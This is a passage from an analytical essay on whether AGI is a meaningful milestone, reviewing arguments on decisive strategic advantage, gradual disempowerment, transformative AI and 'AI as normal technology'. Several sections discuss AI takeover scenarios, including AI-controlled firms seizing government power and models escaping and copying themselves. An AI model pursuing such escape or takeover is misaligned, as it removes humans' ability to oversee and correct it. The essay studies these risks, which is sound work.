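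Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in such a world. He later withdrew the argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had assumed too easily that a lead in time would survive the acceleration. If a firm's technology is 3% better than its rival's and annual growth is 3%, the rival needs a year to reach the firm's present level. If growth then rises to 100% and the firm is still only 3% ahead, the rival needs about 16 days. To keep its one-year lead, the firm would have to become twice as good as its rival.

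Whether a leading project can keep its lead through a gradual takeoff depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is like a race in which each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

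A project that keeps its innovations secret also earns less than competitors that sell theirs and can spend the profits on research and computers. Kokotajlo thought that investors or a government could fund such a project for a few years. Christiano replied that projects that traded would be much faster, because every project needs supplies from the rest of the economy. The example of Germany has the same weakness. One reader pointed out that the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel for tanks from 1939. Another noted that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy. It would need about 17 doublings to match the world economy, so we can learn little about it from a 30-year figure based on great powers.

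Countries are a more plausible case than companies. Christiano himself agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson describes how it might happen without a war. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. In Davidson's simplest model, output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with twice its rival's output and grows by 3% a year at first, while the rival grows by 1.5%. After 30 years its economy is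 11 times as large, and after 33 years it is 101 times as large. (A few months later the formula gives infinite output, so nobody should take it literally.)

Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade grow together. To outgrow everyone else despite trade, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but with its allies it has more than half. Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Preventing this would take a large government effort, against the wishes of companies that want to sell abroad. He also expects American AI to direct workers in existing factories in countries such as Germany, so much of the new technology would be outside the United States from the start. RAND has since built a formal economic model of this kind of self-reinforcing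 lead, and calls the result a decisive economic advantage.

In a LessWrong discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter defended Kokotajlo's original view of leaks, arguing that spies and departing employees work at human speed. If a country makes progress at 100 times the normal pace, a design that takes a year to leak will be behind by a century of ordinary progress. This is a good reply to the worry about theft, but it doesn't apply to a leader who sells the technology or depends on public research, so the main question is how much of the leader's progress stays private.

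Kokotajlo still thinks a company could gain decisive power if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began. He imagines the company, probably already controlled by its own AI systems, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it.

### Losing power without a rival

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without any one actor gaining a decisive advantage. States and firms serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and decision-makers. If AI could fill almost all of these roles more competitively, states and firms would no longer depend on people. Firms would replace their staff, and those that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. A government that could raise its revenue from automated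 industry would have less need for healthy, educated or content citizens. AI would also produce most of what people read and watch. In the past, a culture that left its members unable to work tended to die out, but it could survive in an economy that runs without them.

These changes reinforce one another. People with less economic power have less political influence, so governments do less to protect their income. This can happen without any AI seeking power or plotting with others, and without anyone wanting the outcome.

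The process could begin well before AI can do everything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient than people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, competition would still favour them, and more and more important work would drift away from what people value. The study's usage data cannot show that competition will have this effect, but the mechanism requires neither AGI nor a takeoff.

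Davidson raises a serious objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that wages would disappear, but argues that people would still own the capital and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Truthful AI advisers would warn the leaders of the main countries and AI companies that they were about to lose control, and because there are only dozens of these leaders, they could probably agree to stop it. Davidson therefore thinks the process leaves a dangerous amount of power with a few people, unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

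One of the paper's authors replied that formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government raises or spends the money. Another participant pointed out that the example also counts against the author, because the history behind it looks more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up the rest of their power knowing what had happened to kings who refused.

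For most people, the dispute matters less than it seems, because losing their power for good is decisive for them even if a few dozen owners and officials keep theirs. Davidson's objection matters more for the timing of a response. He suggests leaving most of the work until later, because the problem will develop in plain view and better AI will help to solve it. If he is right, gradual disempowerment hardly changes what anyone should do now. But he underrates the risk that by the time people understand the problem better, they will have less power to do anything about it. A strike works only while an employer needs workers, and a government has most reason to listen to taxpayers while it depends on their taxes.

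They might also resist much sooner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that restrains it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so trends may split or reverse. By "social singularity" he means a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI, whether or not anyone has built it. The arms race that Gubrud feared would be one example. Jedlička makes a smooth decline look less likely, but he does not show that the resistance would succeed.

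### Two alternatives to AGI as the thing to watch

If so much can happen before or without a clear arrival of AGI, planners may do better to watch for "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, in *some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), defined this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than AGI. AI that greatly sped up research in one crucial field might qualify, and so might surveillance or autonomous weapons if they changed the world enough. A machine that could do everything people can would not qualify if nobody used it.

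Open Philanthropy adopted the term "transformative AI" for its grants, but Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. People commonly call smartphones transformative, though they fall far short of this standard. The definition is also hard to apply while the change is happening. Historians can date the Industrial Revolution, but someone living in Britain in 1780 could not have known how far it would go. Transformative AI describes well what planners should care about, but it is a poor signal of when to act because the transition will be well under way by the time everyone agrees that it has arrived.

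In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a more concrete milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She tries to avoid the term AGI because people keep weakening its definition. Her alternative is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, power supply and robots, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines and buildings, mine quartz for silicon wafers, etch new chips and eventually invent replacements for materials that ran out. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

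Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one depends on deployment as well as ability. AI that could run a power plant does not count if people still run all the power plants. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations within about two years of being able to. People who think new technology spreads slowly through the economy will expect a much longer delay, and the milestone makes that disagreement explicit. Cotra debates it in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* with Timothy B. Lee of the publication *Understanding AI*, who thinks self-sufficiency may never come. Their topics include the shortcomings of humanoid robots and the tacit knowledge involved in manufacturing.

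The milestone of a self-sufficient AI population also directly affects the risk of human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon lose its power supply. But Cotra warns that AI might take over the world while still relying on people for physical work, and she expects a period in which nobody can tell how replaceable the remaining workers are. Governments and companies therefore cannot wait until AI is self-sufficient before they take precautions.

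### What remains of the three conditions

The condition that AGI must be achievable still applies almost unchanged. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Kulveit all assume that machines will eventually do most of the work that people do, and their arguments are much weaker without that assumption. Karnofsky's definition loosens the condition somewhat, since AI short of full generality could still transform the world. Suddenness matters less than in the original claim. It affects how much time people have to respond, but slow progress can also end in an irreversible loss of power. Bostrom's meaning of "decisive" is too narrow for such cases, because it requires someone to be able to dominate the world. In gradual disempowerment, people could permanently lose control of their future even if no company or state gained that ability.

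## The case that AGI is not a milestone

Karnofsky and Cotra looked for a better milestone than AGI, but the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no level of AI capability will serve as one. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, classes AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but took decades to do so. Their follow-up a month later, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that businesses, developers and policymakers should carry on as before if a company declares that it has built AGI.

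"AGI Is Not a Milestone" largely accepts the first of the three conditions, that AGI is achievable. It even says that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could reasonably be called a kind of AGI. But it denies that AGI would bring sudden effects or decisive power.

### The contrast with the atomic bomb

People who urge a race to AGI often compare it to the Manhattan Project. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the bomb was a sensible goal for a project, because an explosion leaves no doubt about success and because the weapon had immediate effects, helping to end a war and then reordering world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property.

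The reaction to o3 illustrates the first difference. The model could search the web and run code while reasoning, and the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that these observers had different kinds of work in mind. Developers have to turn general ability into useful products one field at a time, so the same model may be close to automating one job and far from automating another. The argument over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was similar, although Astra was a far stronger model.

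In their view, a better definition would not settle the matter. If a definition relies on test scores, developers can build systems that score well without being much use. OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world, so nobody can check it by testing a system in a laboratory. For example, an AI might know everything a medical researcher knows, but it could not do the researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients. By that definition, people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, after years of using it.

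This is a good argument that nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrives, but it doesn't show that no threshold exists. Kokotajlo's point of no return could also pass unnoticed, and that would be a reason to prepare earlier. So Narayanan and Kapoor also need to show that AGI would have no immediate effects. They argue this on the grounds that capability is different from power and that new technology spreads slowly.

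### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability belongs to the AI system, but its power also depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. In their view, Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two. Proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels are capabilities, but an AI can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions only if someone gives it an account, a budget and some authority. Because people control those things, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that beyond some level of capability humanity could no longer stay in control. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

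It is less clear that people will be free to make this choice. Ajeya Cotra pressed Narayanan on it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk magazine in April 2025. She described a world where human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because any firm that doesn't let AI make the decisions will lose to competitors that do. Narayanan answered that "we're definitely headed for that world", but he was not sure it was a safety risk, and he compared it to running a company today with internet access. The comparison doesn't help his case much. If competition forces every firm to defer to AI, no firm can choose on its own to keep its AI a mere tool, and only a rule that binds all of them would work.

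Narayanan has since taken a harder line. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, he said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were well aligned. He thinks preventing it will be hard and will take both policy and politics.

An AI might also take power that nobody gave it, for instance by breaking into computers. Narayanan told Cotra that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and should build defences that don't depend on escape being difficult. That is sensible advice, but it implies that a capability can sometimes turn directly into power, and how much power then depends on how good the defences are.

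### Why the effects would take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into four stages. First, developers improve the models. Second, someone builds products on them, since few people can do much with a bare language model. Third, early users work out how to use the products. Fourth, whole organisations and industries change to suit the technology. Narayanan said in July that this last stage takes decades and had hardly begun, even in software engineering, which took up AI early.

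Their main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric power source, and they gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which also meant training and hiring workers differently. It took about 40 years to work this out. Narayanan expects the same disappointment for firms that treat AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for employees.

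In software engineering, the work that AI does not do can limit the gain from AI. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for the result. Suppose a project takes 30 days, ten of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 21 days. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 20 days, so the team's output could rise by at most 50%.

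For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI would push economic growth to 10% a year, since the slowest sectors would hold back the others. Some delays also don't depend on intelligence. A new medical treatment can need 10 to 15 years of trials on thousands of patients, and better models would not make patients respond sooner.

### How states gain from a general technology

If AI's benefits come from using it, inventing it first should matter less to states than most people who talk of a race assume. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so secrets get out and other countries catch up within months. They rely on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding for the claim that use matters more than invention.

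In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry, matter more to a country's rise than early dominance of an important new industry. The common account is that such dominance brings exceptional profits and puts a country ahead of its rivals. Ding thinks the benefits of general-purpose technologies come late and go mainly to countries that spread them widely. To do that, a country needs a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to thousands of workplaces, but it need not have made the original breakthrough.

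One of Ding's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. On the common account, Germany should have done so, because it dominated chemicals, the most scientifically advanced industry of the time, and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet in 1913 Germany still produced less per person than Britain. Ding credits the American success to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Britain had pioneered many of the tools, but the United States trained mechanical engineers in large numbers and adopted common standards, so methods that worked in one industry could move easily to the next.

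America also had a huge home market and plentiful raw materials, so this case can't prove that diffusion was the cause. It also concerns economic leadership over several decades. A state can gain a military advantage much faster, because it has to equip only its armed forces, not a whole economy. *AGI is not a milestone* explicitly leaves military AI aside, which is a large omission in an argument that AGI would not bring decisive strategic advantage.

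Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of RAND also reject the idea of a single finish line. They treat the competition between the United States and China as several races at once, so a country can lead in one and trail in another. In May 2025, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor thought China was close behind in models but far behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, which they saw as the real source of America's advantage.

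China's government has put much of its effort into addressing those weaknesses. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. American controls on advanced chips make it harder for China to compete on the largest models, so this emphasis on adoption may reflect necessity as well as belief. Beijing has also shown interest in AGI, perhaps as a hedge in case it proves decisive. The Politburo called for attention to its development in April 2023 (though the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI"), and by 2026 AGI was rising on the government's list of priorities.

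### What a declaration of AGI would change

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an announcement of AGI would call for no particular action. AI companies have strong reasons to make one, since their valuations may rest partly on the promise of AGI. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, businesses should already be running careful experiments on whether AI products improve their own work, and should do the same after an announcement. Governments should help firms and public bodies adopt AI safely. They think a "Manhattan Project for AGI" makes no sense, because its managers could not tell when they had finished or how much more they needed to spend.

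They apply the same test to export controls on chips, which they think can widen the American lead by a few months at most. If AI's effects take 20 years to unfold, a six-month lead is only 2.5% of that period and hardly matters. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, the same six months would bring five years of ordinary progress. The two sides could therefore agree on how far behind China is and still disagree about the controls, because they differ on how quickly AI's effects will follow.

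OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's board withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a newsletter essay, the companies replaced this trigger in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. With billions of dollars at stake, they evidently preferred a fixed date to a condition that depended on the definition of AGI.

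### The exception for self-improving AI

In their May 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because researchers still need computing power and real-world data and tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong. If AI did begin to improve itself rapidly, some of its effects might be sudden even while most of the economy adopted it slowly. They therefore want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, the feedback that Good described.

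They add that AGI is a poor warning sign for self-improvement, because either could arrive long before the other. Measuring how much AI research AI systems are doing would give better warning.

In 2026 Narayanan gave this exception much more attention. He said in July that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He also distinguished between self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence, which people tend to conflate, and argued that none of them guarantees any of the others. He agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, since today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement. His May seminar, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, started from the premise that the automation of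 most cognitive labour is "worth taking seriously".

Narayanan's clearest change of emphasis came in September, when Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research AI had automated. He wrote that even automating every task would bring no discontinuity, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. That control could break down in a fully closed loop, where no people are left in the process. He wrote that regulating such a loop is more important and more practical than regulating superintelligence or limiting computing power.

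This fits his distinction between capability and power, since a company closes the loop by deciding to take people out of it, which it doesn't have to do at any particular test score. Closing the loop is still an event with sharp consequences that governments should plan for. Narayanan has in effect accepted a threshold other than AGI, and has moved from wanting early warning of it to wanting rules about it.

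### Effects that do not wait for adoption

Cotra's main objection is that Narayanan looks for the effects of AI in the wrong place. He asks how long AI will take to do every job, which depends on cautious fields such as medicine and law, while she is concerned with where the first explosive consequences might appear. The people most likely to cause harm will not wait for regulators or worry about what customers prefer. She also fears that AI companies will use their systems mainly for research on AI and chips and put little effort into products, so that the outside world would see only modest changes until the companies had something far more capable.

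Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes AI has to learn many skills through use in real organisations. But when Cotra asked him to imagine AI systems inside the companies leading teams, making procurement decisions and moving significant amounts of money, he called that "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views.

Some of this has happened. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic, which had commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence. Even so, adoption inside at least one AI company has not taken decades. But the report does not show AI with the broad authority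 over people and money that Cotra described.

Research can also change without wide adoption. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near making the kind of surprising connection behind great scientific discoveries. That judgement now looks wrong for mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts how, in November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. No industry had to reorganise first. However, mathematics is close to the best case for rapid effects, because a proof is useful as soon as mathematicians can check it, while a new drug still has to go through trials.

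Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion covers jobs and growth but not misuse. They acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that attackers do not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. For misuse they rely on a separate argument, that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do. For example, programs that search software for security flaws have been far better than unaided people for years, and defenders have used them to make software safer. They admit that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They want governments to invest in those defences because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

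For security, then, planners need to know when a particular dangerous ability becomes available. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio doubts that there will be a single AGI moment, because AI's abilities are so uneven, but he warns in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) that AI may already have dangerous capabilities.

A more fundamental reply is that AI might carry out its own diffusion. Electric motors could not redesign a factory or retrain its workers, but a general AI might be able to plan a reorganisation, write the software for it and teach the staff. The 30-day software project still takes at least 20 days if people do all the work other than coding. If AI also did 18 of those 20 days' work in almost no time, the project would take two days, and the team would be 15 times as productive instead of 1.5 times. AGI, by definition, could do much of that work. It would help less with running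 clinical trials, passing new laws, or persuading customers and staff to trust it. The precedent of electricity therefore probably overstates the delay for firms that can run almost entirely on software, but it is a better guide to hospitals.

Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues that their best objections dispute only the speed and scale of change, not where AI is heading. Self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, and the transformation more gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but says that this is the wrong question. Both criticisms are fair warnings against complacency. They do less to weaken the claim that AGI is not a milestone, because people can agree on where AI is heading and still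 find no point along the way that deserves its own plan. More important for planners, Williams also notes that none of the sceptics' arguments is conclusive, so the chance that they are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

### What the economic figures can show

The available figures on jobs and growth mostly fit slow diffusion. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was a normal technology. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, he found that American economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that seemed vulnerable to automation. Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but not of the risks.

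Older figures on use suggest the same. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI made each of those hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by only about 0.1% to 0.9%, which would be hard to detect in national statistics. The survey predates the coding agents that many firms now depend on, so it probably understates current use.

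Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would soon be nearly extinct, but there are now more of them, and they use AI enthusiastically. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality years ago. In software, Narayanan reports that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies release new versions only moderately faster than before. These cases are strong evidence that jobs don't disappear as soon as AI can do their central task, but weaker evidence about AGI, because in each case people still had other tasks to move to.

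National figures also miss some effects on employment. Layoff figures do not show when a firm stops hiring graduates, and unemployment figures leave out young people who give up looking for work. Even if the figures are stable, an explosion could follow a few years later, as in the slow-takeoff example above.

Slow diffusion is only one explanation for the modest effects so far, which is the hardest problem for this argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees with the sceptics that current models cannot automate all white-collar work. He attributes this to their lack of basic learning abilities. Cotra said similarly in 2025 that AI was still worse than people at noticing its own mistakes and at learning from a few examples. If she and Patel are right, the delay is partly due to shortcomings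 in the models and could shrink quickly once developers fix them. If the main obstacle is how slowly organisations change, better models will make much less difference.

Narayanan's work on reliability is relevant to both explanations. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that their accuracy had risen dramatically, but their reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, because a firm can give it those and have people do the rest. If it fails unpredictably 30% of the time, someone has to check everything it does. Firms that avoid using such an agent are responding sensibly to a defect in the product, and we can't infer from the history of electricity how long that defect will last. Narayanan told Cotra that he thought closing the gap would probably take a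 long time, but that it didn't have to.

They also discussed what would count as evidence against Narayanan's view. Narayanan said it would be "a big shift" if a general-purpose assistant could reliably send emails and book flights with no special setup, and he would want to understand how so many barriers had fallen at once. He would be more convinced by an AI that was trained mostly in a laboratory and could then plan a wedding, or draft an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Either result would suggest that AI can acquire practical skills without years of practice inside real organisations. But if AI learned new jobs as quickly as a good employee and most firms still got little more done, that would be strong evidence that the obstacle lies in the organisations.

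## Whether general capability is achievable, and whether it is one thing

AI does not yet learn a new job as quickly as a good employee does. Some researchers argue that it never will, or that it will need ideas nobody has had yet. Others think the goal is confused because no mind is general, including the human mind. In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of specialised systems could do everything people expect of AGI, even if none of them was a general agent. If Drexler or the critics of the concept are right, powerful AI may still be coming, but planners are wrong to treat the arrival of a general agent as the sign of it.

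### A claimed proof that machines cannot learn to think like people

The boldest case against AGI is mathematical. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle. But the paper claims to prove that nobody can produce such a machine in practice by training it on examples, which is how companies build AI today.

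In their proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under better conditions than any real company. Ingenia can draw error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia's program only has to produce human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10 in a given situation, a random guess is human-like 1% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better than that. In symbols, if |*B*| is the number of possible behaviours and |*B*ₛ| the number that suit situation *s*, the program must succeed with probability at least |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*), where *n* measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster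 than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

To show that even this is out of reach, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable, meaning that large cases would take an astronomical amount of computing. The solver sees a stream of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver knows in advance that one of the two is true.

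Suppose Ingenia had a practical learning method. Anyone could feed it the puzzle's inputs and labels as if they were situations and behaviours, then check the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true. If repeated attempts all failed, the second case would almost certainly be true. The learning method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle, so it cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it properly.

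Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The labels in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of the scrambling programs used in cryptography, which run fast but are practically impossible to work out from examples. Human behaviour has much more structure. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour and still fail on scrambled data. It would not solve the puzzle, so there would be no contradiction.

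Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things computers already do. Every step of the proof stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that programs learn to sort by what they show. Yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012.

This reply defeats the proof as it stands, though it doesn't show that AGI is possible. Repairing the proof would require describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that this behaviour is hard to learn. Even then, the result would be about imitating people, whereas AGI only has to do their work at least as well as they do. A chess engine does that in chess while playing quite unlike a person. Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable is better supported, and Guerzhoy agrees with it.

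*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes another formal argument, that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. It concludes that an AI cannot improve itself by a process that depends on such a certificate. Similar reasoning shows that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running, but programmers can often establish that a particular program stops. A company that uses AI to improve AI needs only tests that are right often enough, so this result is little obstacle to the intelligence explosion that Good described.

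### The argument that a key idea is missing

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines can become as intelligent as people but that language models are the wrong way to get there. He defines intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. Language models learn to predict text, and he considers the real world far too complicated to capture that way. He wants "world models" that learn to predict the results of actions from video, audio and scientific data. According to Brown University (2026), he said the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called that assumption "complete BS". He also has a financial interest in the debate, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to try the alternative.

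LeCun's main evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can. If language models are only the latest example of this pattern, we can infer little from their success at intellectual work about how close they are to the rest of intelligence.

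Nobody can use this kind of argument to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how many ideas are still undiscovered. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). A few months later he said that AGI was possible within five years (The Decoder). The two statements are compatible if he expects researchers to find what is missing soon. Optimists also can't infer much from failing to see an obstacle, because nobody has built AGI and so nobody has a complete list of what it requires.

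If LeCun is right, language models should continue to have trouble with perception, learning from experience and planning in unfamiliar surroundings, however good they become at mathematics and code.

### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, tries several definitions of AGI and finds that none of them works. No system can solve every possible problem in a fixed time, because the "no free lunch" theorem implies that no single method is best for every problem. A system that is good at human kinds of thinking is more plausible, but someone has to decide what counts as thinking. His candidates include falling in love, making a carbonara and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

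The most defensible definition Togelius can find describes AGI as a system that does about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical work, as well and as cheaply as an average professional. But, like OpenAI's definition, it depends on which work is valuable at the time. Monks copied manuscripts until the printing press made their skill unnecessary, and people checked spelling before computers did. Togelius says that this definition, read literally, implies we have already reached AGI several times. A list of tasks fixed in January 2025 would soon be out of date, while a definition that covered all future tasks would take decades to test.

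This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write AGI into a contract, but it matters less to a planner. The printing press took over one task and left people free to do new ones it could not do, whereas AGI could take up the new tasks as well. The ability to learn unfamiliar work therefore matters more than any fixed list of tasks, and researchers can test it directly by giving a system an unfamiliar job and seeing how long it needs.

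LeCun goes further and says that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes his public argument with Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun said that people only think their minds are general, and that they are terrible at chess, for example, because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but that the brain could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

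LeCun and three co-authors replied in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, since real people have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also do useful things people can't.

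LeCun is right that human ability covers very little of what is computable. But that ability was enough for people to dominate the planet, so an AI would need no more generality than people have to upset the balance of power. LeCun's preferred goal, machines that can learn to do most important work better than people, would be at least as disruptive as AGI. Governments would have to prepare for such machines even if no one used the term AGI.

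### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler accepts that AI could become capable of almost everything, but he questions the form it would take. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of AI services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services develop new ones when a customer needs something that no existing service can do. The collection as a whole is general because it can extend itself to any task, but no single system in it has general ability or goals of its own.

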